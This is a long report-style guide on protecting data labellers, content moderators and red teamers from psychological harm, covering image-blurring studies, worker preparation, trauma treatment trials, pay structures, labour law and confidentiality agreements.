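Many workers in the AURA survey didn't have the protective tools that others found useful. Respondents rated video and audio speed controls at 4.1 out of 5, and automatic warnings and automatic verification at 3.9. But 34.3% had no automatic verification, and 38.8% had no automatic clustering. The paper reports that 31.3% couldn't turn video off, but the count it gives, 17 of 67, is 25.4%.

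Some workers had these controls but didn't use them. Of the 67 respondents, 24 could turn off video but never did, and 19 never used the option to turn off sound. One reason may be that filtering an image can hide what the worker has to judge. One interviewee needed a black-and-white filter, while another looked at images unfiltered to understand the context.

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether these tools protect anyone. In the first experiment, 309 American crowdworkers judged 32 still images, 24 of them disturbing, against rules modelled on Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see all the images unaltered, in greyscale or blurred. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes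 and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them involuntarily.

Neither blurring nor greyscale helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and the results fitted "no difference" about 17 to 25 times better than a difference. The blur group reported 1.42 times as many intrusive memories as the group that saw normal images. The margin of error runs from 0.94 to 2.12, so blurring may have changed nothing or doubled the memories, but it probably didn't reduce them much. People who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the hidden details. The researchers suspect that this cancelled the benefit of blurring, though they can't prove it from this experiment.

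Real moderators can often choose whether to use such tools, and having the choice might itself help. In the second experiment, 365 people chose a format for the whole task. Seventy per cent chose normal images, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. The rest chose greyscale (59 people) or blur (51). Anxiety, positive mood and the number of intrusive memories again differed little between formats. The evidence on negative mood was less clear, and a small benefit is possible. People who chose modified images found their intrusive memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people tended to choose those images.

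Even so, two-thirds of those who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blur said it made the images affect them less. People can believe that a tool protects them when it doesn't, so the usefulness ratings in the AURA survey are also weaker evidence of protection.

These results may not hold for professional moderators. Participants saw no videos, had no quota and couldn't adjust the blur image by image, and only about 6% had any moderation experience. Lewitzka and colleagues describe two earlier trials with better results for some tools. In one, mock moderators who controlled the blur with a slider ended in a better mood than those who saw normal images, but those with a fixed blur did not. In the other, real moderators worked for two weeks with normal images and then two weeks with modified ones. Positive mood rose among the 76 who used greyscale and fell among the 37 who used blur,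 and neither tool changed negative mood. All the moderators saw the normal images first, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

An employer should still offer adjustable tools, because some workers want them and the tools seem to do little harm to accuracy. In both experiments, every group averaged more than 13 correct answers on 14 images that clearly broke the rules. But a blurred image should count as a full exposure towards the daily limit.

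Tools also take time to use. If adjusting the blur adds eight seconds to each 72-second item, a labeller can finish 360 items in eight hours instead of 400. A vendor that keeps the quota at 400 in effect punishes labellers for protecting themselves, and most will stop using the tool. The software log will then record heavy use in the first week and almost none a month later.

According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, content moderators said media affected them much more with sound, and some shrank the picture and turned the audio off. A red teamer can't mute a voice chatbot while attacking it, but colleagues who check the result later could read a transcript.

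### Preparing the worker

People can give informed consent only if they know what they are agreeing to while they can still refuse. A participant in an AURA workshop said that their team was advertising a job with an "absurdly vague" description. A warning that the work "may include sensitive content" isn't enough for someone who will read about child abuse for half of every shift. Zhang and colleagues recommend that job adverts list the types of content in the data. A useful advert would also give the format of that content, the expected number of severe items per day, and the effects that some workers have reported.

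Even a precise description may not tell people how they will react. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing new recruits AI-generated examples of each type of content, which avoids using real victims' images for training. The employer should pay for this trial and hold it before the recruit gives up another job or moves to another country. It should start with the mildest examples, let the recruit stop at any point, and allow a few days to decide. Nobody has tested whether a trial like this predicts who will become ill. Its main value is that it shows people more about the job than an advert could, before they decide whether to take it.

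Some employers also screen applicants. TaskUs uses a psychological test intended to predict who will do well and to reduce the risk of harm, and has applicants confirm in interviews that they understand the work. Screening may keep out some vulnerable people, but it also gives applicants a reason to hide past illness. Employers shouldn't use it to justify heavier workloads on the grounds that the team is resilient.

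Workers also need to be able to refuse later on. For *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the contractors who labelled prompts and model replies were warned about the content and could skip any item they found distressing. They received an additional stipend for safety-related work and access to mental health support. This shows that a buyer can offer such terms to people who aren't employees. The paper doesn't state whether contractors who skipped many items kept the full stipend, which workers would need to know.

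A right to refuse means little if workers lose pay for using it. Workers should be able to refuse a whole category, such as sexual violence, and get other work at the same rate. Skipped items should not count against their quota or accuracy score. The vendor should record how often people refuse, without telling supervisors who refused. If a large team labels severe material for months and nobody refuses, the most likely explanation is that people don't believe they can.

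*When Testing AI Tests Us* also suggests that red teamers prepare using two habits from journalists who handle traumatic images. Before starting, the journalists ask someone who has seen similar material what it is like. They also write down their early signs of stress, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the point of the job or feeling sick, so that they know when to cut back. Researchers haven't tested these habits on red teamers, but the habits take little effort and don't require anyone to describe the material to a manager.

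The main evidence for resilience training is limited. Savio and colleagues followed TaskUs moderators in a programme that taught skills such as calming the nervous system and managing one's inner voice. TaskUs ran the programme and employed all six researchers. The study also had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the training.

For the 131 moderators with a final measurement, only about 11 months separated the first and last scores. The paper describes the period as 18 months, which is how long the surveys ran. The moderators' secondary trauma scores rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50, a change small enough to be chance. Burnout rose slightly, and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly. Resilience, which the programme was meant to increase, fell from 35.7 to 34.9 out of 40.

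The researchers also report that stress stayed stable, but no participant had a stress score from both the first and last stages. The average score for everyone measured rose from 12.0 to 15.1 out of 40. Because the two averages come from different people, the rise doesn't prove that stress increased, but it doesn't support the claim of stability either.

Savio and colleagues call the secondary trauma result a sign of the programme's "protective effect", though they accept that they can't draw firm conclusions about cause. A fairer reading is that the moderators who stayed did not get much worse. The training may have helped, or the company may have hired unusually resilient people. The researchers suggest comparing different programmes, which would test the training without denying anyone support. Until someone makes that comparison, a buyer should treat resilience training as an optional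 extra, not as a reason to raise anyone's exposure.

### Treating the harm

Vendors often use "counselling" and "wellness" interchangeably. A wellness coach can lead a breathing exercise or a group discussion. A licensed clinician can diagnose and treat an illness or refer someone to a psychiatrist, and is bound by professional rules on confidentiality. A team may benefit from both, but a worker with daily panic attacks needs a clinician. Buyers should ask how many licensed clinicians there are, how long workers wait for an individual appointment, and whether workers can choose what to talk about. One AURA interviewee found therapy at work a waste because the sessions excluded problems from outside work.

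Spence and DeMarco found some evidence that wellbeing services help. Of the 159 moderators who said whether they had used their employer's service, 109 had. They had lower secondary trauma scores than those who hadn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. In earlier work, the researchers had found no link between using such services and mental health.

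These comparisons probably can't measure how much the service helps. People who feel worse are more likely to seek help, which can hide a real benefit. Those who trust their employer may be both healthier and more willing to go, which would exaggerate the benefit. Sixty-one per cent of moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health, but as with blurring, these answers don't prove that they got better.

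The result on confidentiality was much stronger. Moderators who worried that the service might not be confidential had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing than those who didn't. Distress can make people more suspicious, so it may partly cause the worry. But a worker who thinks the counsellor reports to a manager has good reason to say little. The researchers suggest that some people attend sessions without engaging fully, which would not show up in attendance figures.

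The client should therefore pay an independent provider that does not report to the vendor. Workers should book directly, without a supervisor's approval, and the provider's invoices should contain no names. Asking workers anonymously "Could your manager find out what you say here?" is a better check of whether they trust the service to be confidential than counting the sessions booked. *When Testing AI Tests Us* also reports that moderators avoid counsellors for fear of traumatising them, so the provider should send clinicians with experience of this work. The paper recommends paid peer supporters, including former moderators, for workers who prefer to talk to someone who has done the job.

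Treatment may also require a change of work. *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard therapies for PTSD usually take 8 to 12 sessions with a specialist, and that experts don't recommend them for people who still face trauma. A moderator who returns to the severe queue after each session may get little from therapy. The employer should offer harmless work at full pay for as long as the clinician advises.

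Beckenstrom and colleagues tested a shorter treatment that uses the computer game Tetris. A person briefly recalls one intrusive memory and then plays for 20 minutes, imagining how each falling block will look when it turns. In theory, imagining the blocks uses the same mental resources as the picture in the memory. If the two compete for those resources while the brain is storing the memory again, the picture should come back less often.

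In *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* (2024), Kanstrup, Singh and colleagues tried the method on Swedish health workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They randomly assigned 73 people to the Tetris treatment and 71 to a philosophy podcast. Five weeks later, the typical person in the Tetris group had one intrusive memory a week, compared with five in the podcast group. The Tetris group also had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress for up to six months.

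The British trial by Beckenstrom and colleagues tested the treatment against listening to Mozart and against usual care. All participants were health care workers who had at least three intrusive memories a week. The figures for intrusive memories below are weekly medians.

| | Tetris treatment | Mozart | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 40 | 39 | 20 |
| People with data for week 4 | 26 | 31 | 19 |
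| Intrusive memories before treatment | 11.5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Intrusive memories in week 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Intrusive memories in week 24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

This is a large effect for one guided hour and some practice at home, and PTSD symptoms fell too. The Mozart group expected slightly more benefit from their treatment than the Tetris group did, so expectations alone probably don't explain the result.

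The missing data are the main weakness. Fourteen of the 40 people in the Tetris group gave no data for week 4. If they left because the treatment wasn't working, the true benefit is smaller. The paper reports that 28 people, or 70%, were free of intrusive memories by week 24, but only 25 supplied data that week. The figure of 28 seems to come from applying the statistical model's 70% estimate to all 40. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the digital platform, and another invented the treatment and founded a company of her own. The paper mentions an earlier trial that found no benefit. Even so, two randomised trials with active comparison groups are better evidence than exists for anything else an employer can offer moderators.

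It is uncertain whether the treatment suits people who see new material every day. About half of the British health workers described exposure to trauma as an ongoing part of their job, and 31% of those who answered reported a new traumatic event at work by week 4. But the average was about one new event in those four weeks, and a moderator may see dozens of severe items in a day. Each session deals with one memory, so the treatment couldn't be used for everything a moderator sees. It could plausibly help with the few images that keep coming back, including those that come from reading, but it is less likely to help a red teamer whose problem is guilt.

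Playing Tetris in a break room differs from the guided treatment. Beckenstrom and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which the full method worked better than Tetris without the step of recalling a memory. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that playing Tetris or taking a walk was enough after an occasional disturbing image, and that such activities should perhaps be compulsory for people who do the work all day. An employer could reasonably offer the guided version to workers with intrusive memories and measure the results, but should not use the game as a reason to send someone back to the queue sooner.

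Care also has to continue after the job ends. Spence and DeMarco point out that secondary trauma may not appear immediately, and many labelling contracts last only months. No study has established how long aftercare should last, but a year of free access to the same clinician is a reasonable minimum, with more for anyone still in treatment. The client should pay for it in advance, because a vendor can lose the contract, as Sama did, or run out of money. A simple way to check whether former workers can get this care is to phone the provider as one of them would and ask for an appointment.

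### Measures for a freelancer at home

A freelancer has no break room, shift supervisor or company clinic, so protection works best when the platform builds it into the task. Keeping harmful material away from human viewers works as well for freelancers as for employees, because it happens before anyone receives a task. Category warnings, adjustable blur and a skip button also work at home. The TikTok annotators in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* learned about the content before accepting the task and could pause, and the researchers did not use a payment system that rejects work. A skip button does not protect workers if the platform pays only for completed items, because they lose money each time they skip one.

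Daily limits are only partly effective. A platform can stop sending severe tasks after two hours, but the freelancer can open an account elsewhere and do two more. Rotating workers between tasks is also less effective when the only paid tasks available are severe. The platform can help by mixing harmless items into each batch and paying workers for their time, including breaks.

*Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* advises people who moderate from home to take regular breaks, avoid overtime and set clear boundaries around their hours, workspace and role. This is good advice, but someone who needs the money may not be able to follow it. Working from home can also affect the people a moderator lives with. One worker in the AURA study compared seeking comfort from family to exposing them to "second-hand smoke". Headphones and a screen that others can't see protect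 the household, but they don't give the worker anyone to talk to.

Remote care can fill part of that gap. In both Tetris trials, guides led people through the first session by phone or video, and the British trial did not require them to have mental health qualifications. A platform could offer this to workers with intrusive memories. It could also give every worker a code, valid even after their account closes, for sessions with an independent clinician. *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests an online group outside the company's control and a professional body that could arrange health cover across many short contracts. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA arranges such cover for members who earn about $27,540 or work more than 106 days.

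A buyer can check most of these protections by joining the platform as a worker. After accepting a severe task, skipping several items and taking a break, the buyer can see whether their pay, accuracy score or supply of new tasks has changed.

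## Setting pay and employment terms

Whether workers take breaks, skip items or call in sick depends partly on how much pay they lose by doing so. A hypothetical labeller who has to judge 800 items in an eight-hour shift has 36 seconds for each. At $2 an hour, she earns $16 a day, or 2 cents an item.

### How pay discourages breaks, refusals and sick leave

An all-or-nothing bonus can discourage breaks more than a piece rate does, even when the basic wage is guaranteed. Suppose a labeller stops for ten minutes after a disturbing video, long enough to judge about 17 items. She loses nothing on an hourly wage with no quota, and about 33 cents on a piece rate of 2 cents an item. If the vendor instead pays a wage plus a $3 bonus for finishing all 800 items, the break can cost her $3 by stopping her from finishing.

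Accuracy bonuses are a problem because they give workers a reason to unblur a picture or replay a clip with the sound on. If skipped items count as errors, workers also have a reason not to refuse any.

Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers out of ten, found similar pressures at the vendor Appen's office in Cavite, in the Philippines. Appen gives workers 30 minutes of paid breaks a day. But some projects require eight hours of "tool time", a count of active work that stops after two minutes without activity. Workers on these projects said they were afraid to take their full breaks. One said annotators asked colleagues to click their mouse for them while they went to the toilet.

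Appen's data workers had no paid leave in their first year, because Philippine law requires only five days, and only after a year of service. Workers said they made up for sick days by working on their days off. In November 2024, Appen gave content moderators ten extra paid "reset days" a year, which is a real improvement, but only for workers with that job title.

Short contracts make it riskier for workers to refuse work. Appen hires people for the length of a client's project and can send them home unpaid when work runs out. Managers told Fairwork that this usually lasts no more than a week, but one worker said she had waited months. Another said, "If we say we can't handle the workload, we risk losing our jobs." Workers at Sama's offices in Kenya and Uganda say they are "benched" when they wait unpaid between contracts. They told Fairwork (2025) that they worked longer hours and kept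 quiet about problems because they feared being benched. Sama's casual workers also had no paid sick leave.

Fairwork interviewed 14 people at Appen and 32 at Sama, and surveyed another 129 at Appen, about 9% of the data workers there. Sama did not allow a site visit or a survey of all its staff. The evidence shows how these pay systems work, but not how many workers skip breaks because of them.

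Some of the faults are easy to fix. Sama's workers said that wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours, so attending one could mean unpaid overtime. Sama has since changed its policy to count the sessions as working time. It also began to set daily targets automatically from the team's average output. That average includes people who worked through their breaks, so everyone's target rises as more people skip them. A vendor should base the target on shifts in which workers took every break.

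### Wages in five countries

A living wage is the amount a worker needs for a basic but decent life, and it is often well above the legal minimum. The table compares pay with both where possible. The 2025 figures for Kenya and those for the Philippines come from Fairwork, and TIME reported the Kenyan moderators' pay in 2022. The Indian figures come from the news site Context, and the American ones from the survey by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity.

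| Workers and year | Pay | Legal minimum | Whether it covers living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya: lowest-paid Facebook moderators at Sama, 2022 | About 50,000 shillings ($439) a month after tax, or $2.20 an hour | $1.52 an hour for a Nairobi receptionist | No living-wage comparison |
| Kenya: lowest-paid staff at Sama, 2025 | 30,805 shillings ($238) a month | Lower than Sama's pay | Below independent living-wage estimates |
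| Ghana: Meta's moderators in Accra, 2025 | Base of about 1,300 cedis (£64) a month; total disputed | About 539 cedis a month | Disputed |
| Philippines: Appen data workers, 2024–25 | Basic pay of 644 pesos a day | 560 pesos a day | Living wage of 1,146 pesos a day |
| India: annotators at outsourcing firms, 2023 | 15,000–25,000 rupees ($183–$305) a month | Varies by state and job | "Very good" for a village, according to one firm's founder |
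| United States: data workers, 2025 | Median of $15 an hour | $7.25 federal; higher in many states | 25% relied on public assistance |

The table is mainly useful for comparing each wage with local standards. It is a poor guide to which country pays best, because the jobs differ and some figures are before tax and others after it.

Appen's basic pay was 15% above the legal minimum but only 56% of the living wage calculated by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group. Appen argued that IBON's figure describes what a whole family needs, so two earners could reach it together. IBON told Fairwork to apply it to each worker, because nobody can estimate how many people in a family have jobs. Appen has a point, since IBON publishes it as a "family living wage" and a single person may manage on less. But 57% of the workers who answered the survey worried about living costs always or most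 of the time.

Sama told Fairwork that it used the Anker method, a standard way to estimate living wages, but its calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. A buyer who sees "living wage" in a vendor's proposal should therefore ask who calculated it and how many people it is meant to support.

The Kenyan moderators' 2022 pay reflected a raise of 20,000 shillings a month before tax, which Sama announced two weeks after TIME exposed their working conditions. Before the raise, the lowest-paid moderators earned about $1.50 an hour, almost exactly the minimum wage for a receptionist. When Majorel took over the work, it offered recruits less than Sama had paid, according to a source in WIRED's *Meta Lurches Toward Another Moderation Crisis*. WIRED also cites a 2019 report that American moderators earned $15 an hour, the same as the median for American data workers in the survey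 six years later.

### The dispute over pay in Accra

The contracts the Guardian saw set a base wage of about 1,300 cedis a month, just over £64, with performance bonuses of up to about 4,900 cedis (£243). Teleperformance, which owns Majorel, replied that Ghanaian moderators earned roughly 10 times the minimum wage each month, and those from abroad roughly 16 times. The Ghanaian news site Graphic Online carried both accounts.

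Ghana's minimum wage explains most of the apparent contradiction. It was 19.97 cedis a day in 2025, according to Ghana's Fair Wages and Salaries Commission. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026) multiplies the daily rate by 27 to convert it to a monthly one, which gives about 539 cedis (£27). The base wage is 2.4 times that amount, which agrees with another statement by Teleperformance, reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, that base pay was more than double the minimum. Ten times the minimum is about 5,400 cedis. A moderator who earned the base wage and the largest bonus would get 6,200 cedis, or 11.5 times the minimum.

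So a worker's base pay can be £64 while their total pay is 10 times the minimum wage. That worker may still struggle to pay the bills, because 10 times the £27 minimum wage is only about £270. The Guardian put the cost of living in Accra well above £243, though housing from the employer would reduce it for some workers.

The two sides still disagree about what a moderator has to do to get the rest of the money. Teleperformance says its totals include allowances for transport, language and the project, which it pays regardless of performance. Foxglove says workers get their full pay only if they hit Meta's targets. The package may contain both kinds of payment. But if Teleperformance is right, a Ghanaian moderator can count on about 4,100 cedis a month on top of the base wage, and the pressure to skip breaks is much weaker than the workers claim.

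To find out how much of a worker's pay depends on performance, a buyer should compare the worker's payslip for a month in which they met every target with one for a month in which they missed several or were ill. The "16 times" figure doesn't show this amount, and neither does Meta's statement that its contractors must pay above the local industry standard, because that standard compares pay between outsourcing firms.

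### Whether better pay makes up for the risk

Many people take these jobs because they are better than anything else they can find. Anu K, who has a master's degree and lives in a small town in Kerala, was at home with her children when a nearby annotation firm began hiring women. She told Context that the work was interesting, that she earned about $220 a month without night shifts, and that it was her best option. A Nigerian who rated data for the outsourcing firm Hugo found the work exhausting, but his payslip showed that he earned about four times the national minimum wage. In the Philippines, a freelance annotator's monthly income rose from 12,000 pesos in 2019 to about 40,000 in 2023.

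Defenders of the industry can make a strong case from examples like these. A wage that would be shamefully low in California may cover school fees in Nairobi. Workers know their alternatives better than foreign campaigners do, and a client that leaves to avoid criticism can put hundreds of them out of work, as happened at Sama. When Sama ended its labelling for OpenAI, the labellers objected that the job supported their families. Higher labour standards could also lead clients to buy fewer labels or replace people with software. Anyone who ignores these risks may deprive workers of jobs they want.

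This is a good reason to keep buying the work and to avoid sudden withdrawals, but a much weaker reason to accept the risk to workers' health. Context doesn't describe Anu or the Filipino freelancer handling abuse or violence, so their satisfaction is little evidence of how people who do feel. Higher pay can compensate workers for a danger only if they knew about it when they accepted the pay. Recruits who think they will be sorting scam messages haven't accepted their salary as compensation for looking at child abuse, however high it is.

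By the time workers find out what the job involves, some have left another job or moved to another country. Their decision to stay shows that leaving now would be worse, but not that they would have accepted the job if they had known.

The harm also falls unevenly. Suppose a labelling job pays $300 a month and the worker's best alternative pays $200. After a year, the labeller is $1,200 better off. If the work then makes them too ill to do any job for six months, they lose the $1,200 they could have earned in the alternative job, which cancels the gain even before they pay for treatment. Colleagues who stay well keep their gain. A modest pay rise for everyone doesn't make up for the ill worker's loss, whereas sick pay and free treatment go to the people who need them.

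Extra pay for labelling severe material is still fair once the employer has reduced the exposure and told workers about the risk that remains. But the prospect of losing it can deter workers from asking for a transfer. At Sama, OpenAI's labellers lost a $70 monthly bonus when they moved to milder work. Workers who move for health reasons should therefore keep the extra pay until their contract ends.

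### What changes for freelancers

Freelancers bear costs that an employer would normally pay. Alejandra, a Peruvian profiled in Fairwork's (2025) report on online work platforms, worked six to nine hours a day on Appen's platform, including unpaid training and qualification tests. She aimed for $10 to $15 a day, but some days made only $1 to $3. In 2023 she needed surgery for a torn retina. The first session cost $300, her parents helped pay for two more, and she earned nothing for two months. Nobody established that screen work caused the injury, but an employee with sick pay would still have had an income.

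In September 2024, Alejandra found her account deactivated the day after she earned $30, her daily limit. She asked for help several times, but four months later she still didn't know why. Platforms can also cut off whole countries. Aapti Institute and GIZ describe companies that abruptly block or leave a country, ending paid work for all their workers there.

Unpaid time also lowers workers' effective hourly pay in rich countries. The median respondent to the American survey had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. Spending another three unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks would reduce that hourly pay to about $13.60, and eight unpaid hours would reduce it to $11.76. About a quarter of respondents waited more than eight hours a week. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, although some of the rest may have had it from another source. More than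 half of those with an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Buyers can start with Fairwork's latest scores for 16 platforms. Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers scored 0 out of 10, Clickworker 1, Remotasks 2, Appen's freelance platform 3 and Prolific 5. The three platforms that scored 8 were Translated, which sells translation, and two general freelance marketplaces, ComeUp and Elharefa. Only four of the 16 earned the point for paying at least the local minimum wage, and none of the six data-work platforms above did.

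Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks enough evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove a violation. A high score can reflect recent promises. Elharefa rose from 1 to 8 largely by rewriting its terms, and Fairwork says it still has to check whether the changes help workers. Buyers should look at the individual points as well as the total. Remotasks earned both of its points for working conditions, including one for reducing health and safety risks, but none for pay or contracts. It has begun paying workers for the time they spend loading and reading tasks, a change that other platforms could copy.

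In Fairwork's survey of 776 platform workers, 31% said they had gone unpaid for some work, and 40% didn't know they could appeal a platform's decision. A buyer that uses freelancers to label harmful material should pay them for tests, training and any time they spend waiting because it asked them to be available. Before closing an account, the platform should give the worker a reason and have a person review the decision. It should pay what it owes even if it closes the account. The buyer should also fund insurance that covers lost income and psychological injury, because a freelancer usually has no employer to claim from.

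Hiring freelancers as employees would solve only some of these problems. Appen's staff in the Philippines are employees and can still wait weeks without pay. Tinkogroup, an Estonian vendor whose remote workers are mostly in Ukraine, made 15 changes during a review by Fairwork (2026) but still offered no paid leave or protection for lost income.

### What India's labour codes leave out

India has combined its older labour laws into four codes. Singh (2026), in *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation*, argues that the codes were designed for factories and don't address psychological harm, the main danger in content moderation. The occupational safety code's special rules for hazardous processes cover only chemical, toxic or physical manufacturing. Its list of occupational diseases includes lead poisoning but not PTSD or secondary trauma. According to Singh,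 moderators therefore have no statutory right to compensation or employer-funded psychiatric care for these conditions.

The wage code extends the minimum wage to all workers, but Singh doubts it can control piece rates. If a platform pays 1 rupee an item, the hourly wage depends on how fast someone works and how long they spend waiting. The code also does not require extra pay for material that is psychologically hard to view.

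The social security code recognises gig and platform workers for the first time. Singh warns that firms can put people they should employ in this category to avoid severance pay and limits on working hours. The industrial relations code excludes these workers from its definition of an employee, so they don't have its right to form recognised unions. These rules could affect most Indian annotators. Context reported an estimate of about 50,000 freelancers in 2023, compared with 20,000 full-time staff at outsourcing firms.

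In *Sukdeb Saha v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to life includes mental health. Singh finds some hope in the ruling and argues that courts must now read it into labour law. But the case concerned educational institutions, so a moderator relying on it would need a court to extend it. Rules from February 2026 also require platforms to remove unlawful content faster. Singh expects this to raise quotas, which is plausible, though the article gives no figures.

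A buyer's contract can require the vendor to treat PTSD and secondary trauma as work injuries, with paid leave and treatment, even if India doesn't amend the codes. Sama's illness and injury policy already covers mental health conditions caused by work, so an outsourcing firm can adopt such a rule.

### What a four-hour limit costs, and who pays

Suppose the buyer in the opening example limits the labeller to four hours of severe material a day (an illustrative figure, not a proven safe limit). At 36 seconds each, she now judges 400 items a day. If she still earns $16 a day, the wage cost rises from 2 cents to 4 cents an item.

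| Arrangement | Severe items a day | Worker's daily pay | Wage cost per item | Who bears the cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 800 | $16 | 2 cents | Nobody |
| Client covers the full wage | 400 | $16 | 4 cents | Client |
| Client still covers only 2 cents an item | 400 | $16 | 4 cents | Vendor |
| Vendor pays only for the four hours | 400 | $8 | 2 cents | Worker, in lost pay |
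| Vendor keeps the old quota | 800 | $16 | 2 cents | Worker, who has 18 seconds an item |

If the contract sets a fixed price per label, the vendor bears the cost first. It then has a strong reason to pass the cost on to workers by cutting their pay or doubling their pace. The client can easily miss either change because labels keep arriving at the agreed price.

Wages should cost at most 4 cents per severe item. If the labeller spends her other four hours on harmless work for which another client pays $8, that cost falls back to 2 cents. Wages may be a small part of what the client pays. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, 800 items a day would cost the client 12.5 cents each, and another 2 cents for wages would add 16%. The full increase would be larger, because the vendor would need more desks and supervisors to produce the same number of labels.

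The client should pay, because it decides how much severe material it needs and usually has the most money. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports annual net profits of $62 billion at Meta and $589 million at Teleperformance. A small AI company may not have profits like these, but it can order fewer labels.

To keep the cost from falling on the vendor, and through the vendor on workers, the contract should include terms like these:

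- The client pays for each labeller's full eight-hour day, minus any hours that the vendor sells to another client. No more than four of the eight hours may involve severe material.
- The daily target for severe material is at most 400 items, and it falls when items take longer than 36 seconds.
- Workers receive the full day's wage when they reach the limit, skip items, take breaks or are off sick.
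- The client allows for the limit in its deadlines and charges no penalty for delays that result from it.
- If the client runs out of work or ends the project early, it pays the team's wages for a notice period of at least 60 days.
- An independent auditor compares a sample of payslips with the wages in the contract and reports to the client without naming workers.

Without the payslip check, a client could pay 4 cents and the vendor could keep the extra 2. Outsiders can rarely check this. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, according to SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies.

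The client also has to set these terms before it asks for bids. If one vendor includes the limit in its price and another leaves it out, the second will look cheaper and probably win. Fixing the wage, target and limit for every bidder makes vendors compete on management and training instead. A client that can't afford 4 cents an item can keep its budget at $16 a day, buy 400 labels instead of 800, and choose more carefully which items a person needs to see.

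## Writing confidentiality agreements that leave workers free to seek help

Vendors commonly have labellers and moderators sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they start. A labeller who believes her contract forbids her to describe what she read that day can suffer alone, even with fair pay and a free therapist. Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, so a buyer needs an agreement that protects that information and leaves workers free to talk about everything else.

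### What companies can fairly keep secret

The strongest reason for an NDA is users' privacy. Moderators open private messages that someone has reported, and some raters read real conversations in which people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs or thoughts of suicide. These people didn't agree to let a stranger retell their stories, and a worker who identifies one of them can seriously harm that person.

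Companies also need to hide some details of how they enforce their rules. Suppose a platform's software flags any account that posts the same link ten times in an hour. A spammer who learns this will post it nine times. Platforms publish their general rules so that users can follow them, but publishing a threshold like this mostly helps people evade it.

Unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses are a bigger concern in AI work than in moderation. Moderators mostly judge posts that other people have already seen, so a leak rarely gives anyone a new way to do harm. A red teamer may know a series of prompts that gets a model to explain how to make a poison. Anyone who copies those prompts can use them until the developer fixes the fault, and the prompts may work on other companies' models too. Red teamers also test models before release, when a leak could help a competitor or expose a system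 with unfinished safeguards.

California accepted part of this argument in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The law lets developers black out parts of the safety documents they must publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. Developers must then describe what kind of information they removed, justify the removal and keep the full version for five years. An NDA could likewise name each kind of secret it covers and explain why it must stay confidential.

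Most of these secrets also need to be kept only for a limited time. Security researchers who find a fault in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Faults in AI models can be harder to fix, so they may need a longer deadline. A red teamer's duty of silence can still end once the client has fixed the fault. The need to protect a model until it is fixed is no reason to stop workers from talking about their nightmares, wages or daily quotas.

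### What workers believe they have signed

Onyango, a young Kenyan labeller on work subcontracted by Meta and OpenAI, told Equidem's interviewers that his NDA stopped him from sharing anything with his family. "I have kept everything bottled inside of me," he said. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), who both work with Equidem, quote him in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* and report that many workers are afraid to talk even to their therapists about what they have seen.

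Equidem also had trouble finding people to interview. In Colombia, 75 of the 105 workers it approached declined, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers and union leaders, who know these workers well, blamed NDAs. But their explanation is second-hand, and some workers may have declined because they were busy or feared for their jobs regardless of any NDA.

Confidentiality agreements can also cover the terms of the job. In BehanBox's *Living In A Ghost World, These Data Workers Make the Internet Possible*, Indian women who worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, Telus and Microworker said their NDAs barred them from sharing details of their contracts. If they were right, they couldn't compare piece rates with other workers. Telling workers in Accra not to name Meta also makes it harder for them to complain publicly about the company that sets the targets.

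Workers who speak to reporters can face accusations from their employers. Renso Bajala, a former worker at an outsourcing firm in the Philippines, described his job to Rest of World, a technology news site. He later told a panel that his employer had accused him of breaching his NDA. BehanBox's account doesn't include the employer's side or the clause the employer relied on, and it mentions no lawsuit or fine. But an accusation can frighten other workers even if it never reaches a court.

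A suspension can also discourage workers from speaking up. UNI Global Union describes a content moderator who testified to Germany's parliament in 2023. His employer suspended him, and he got his job back only after his union took legal action. Colleagues who saw this had a reason to keep quiet, whatever his contract contained.

NDAs didn't stop 185 former Sama moderators in Kenya from suing. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports on a claim in which a worker codenamed MAE alleges intimidation and dismissals. But people who have already lost their jobs have less to fear from suing than people who still need their next contract.

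These accounts are good evidence of what workers believe and how some employers behave, but weak evidence of what the contracts contain, because none of them quotes an NDA. In an article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the sociologist Antonio Casilli has called European moderators' contracts "NDAs disguised as work contracts", but a buyer would still have to read the contracts to know their terms.

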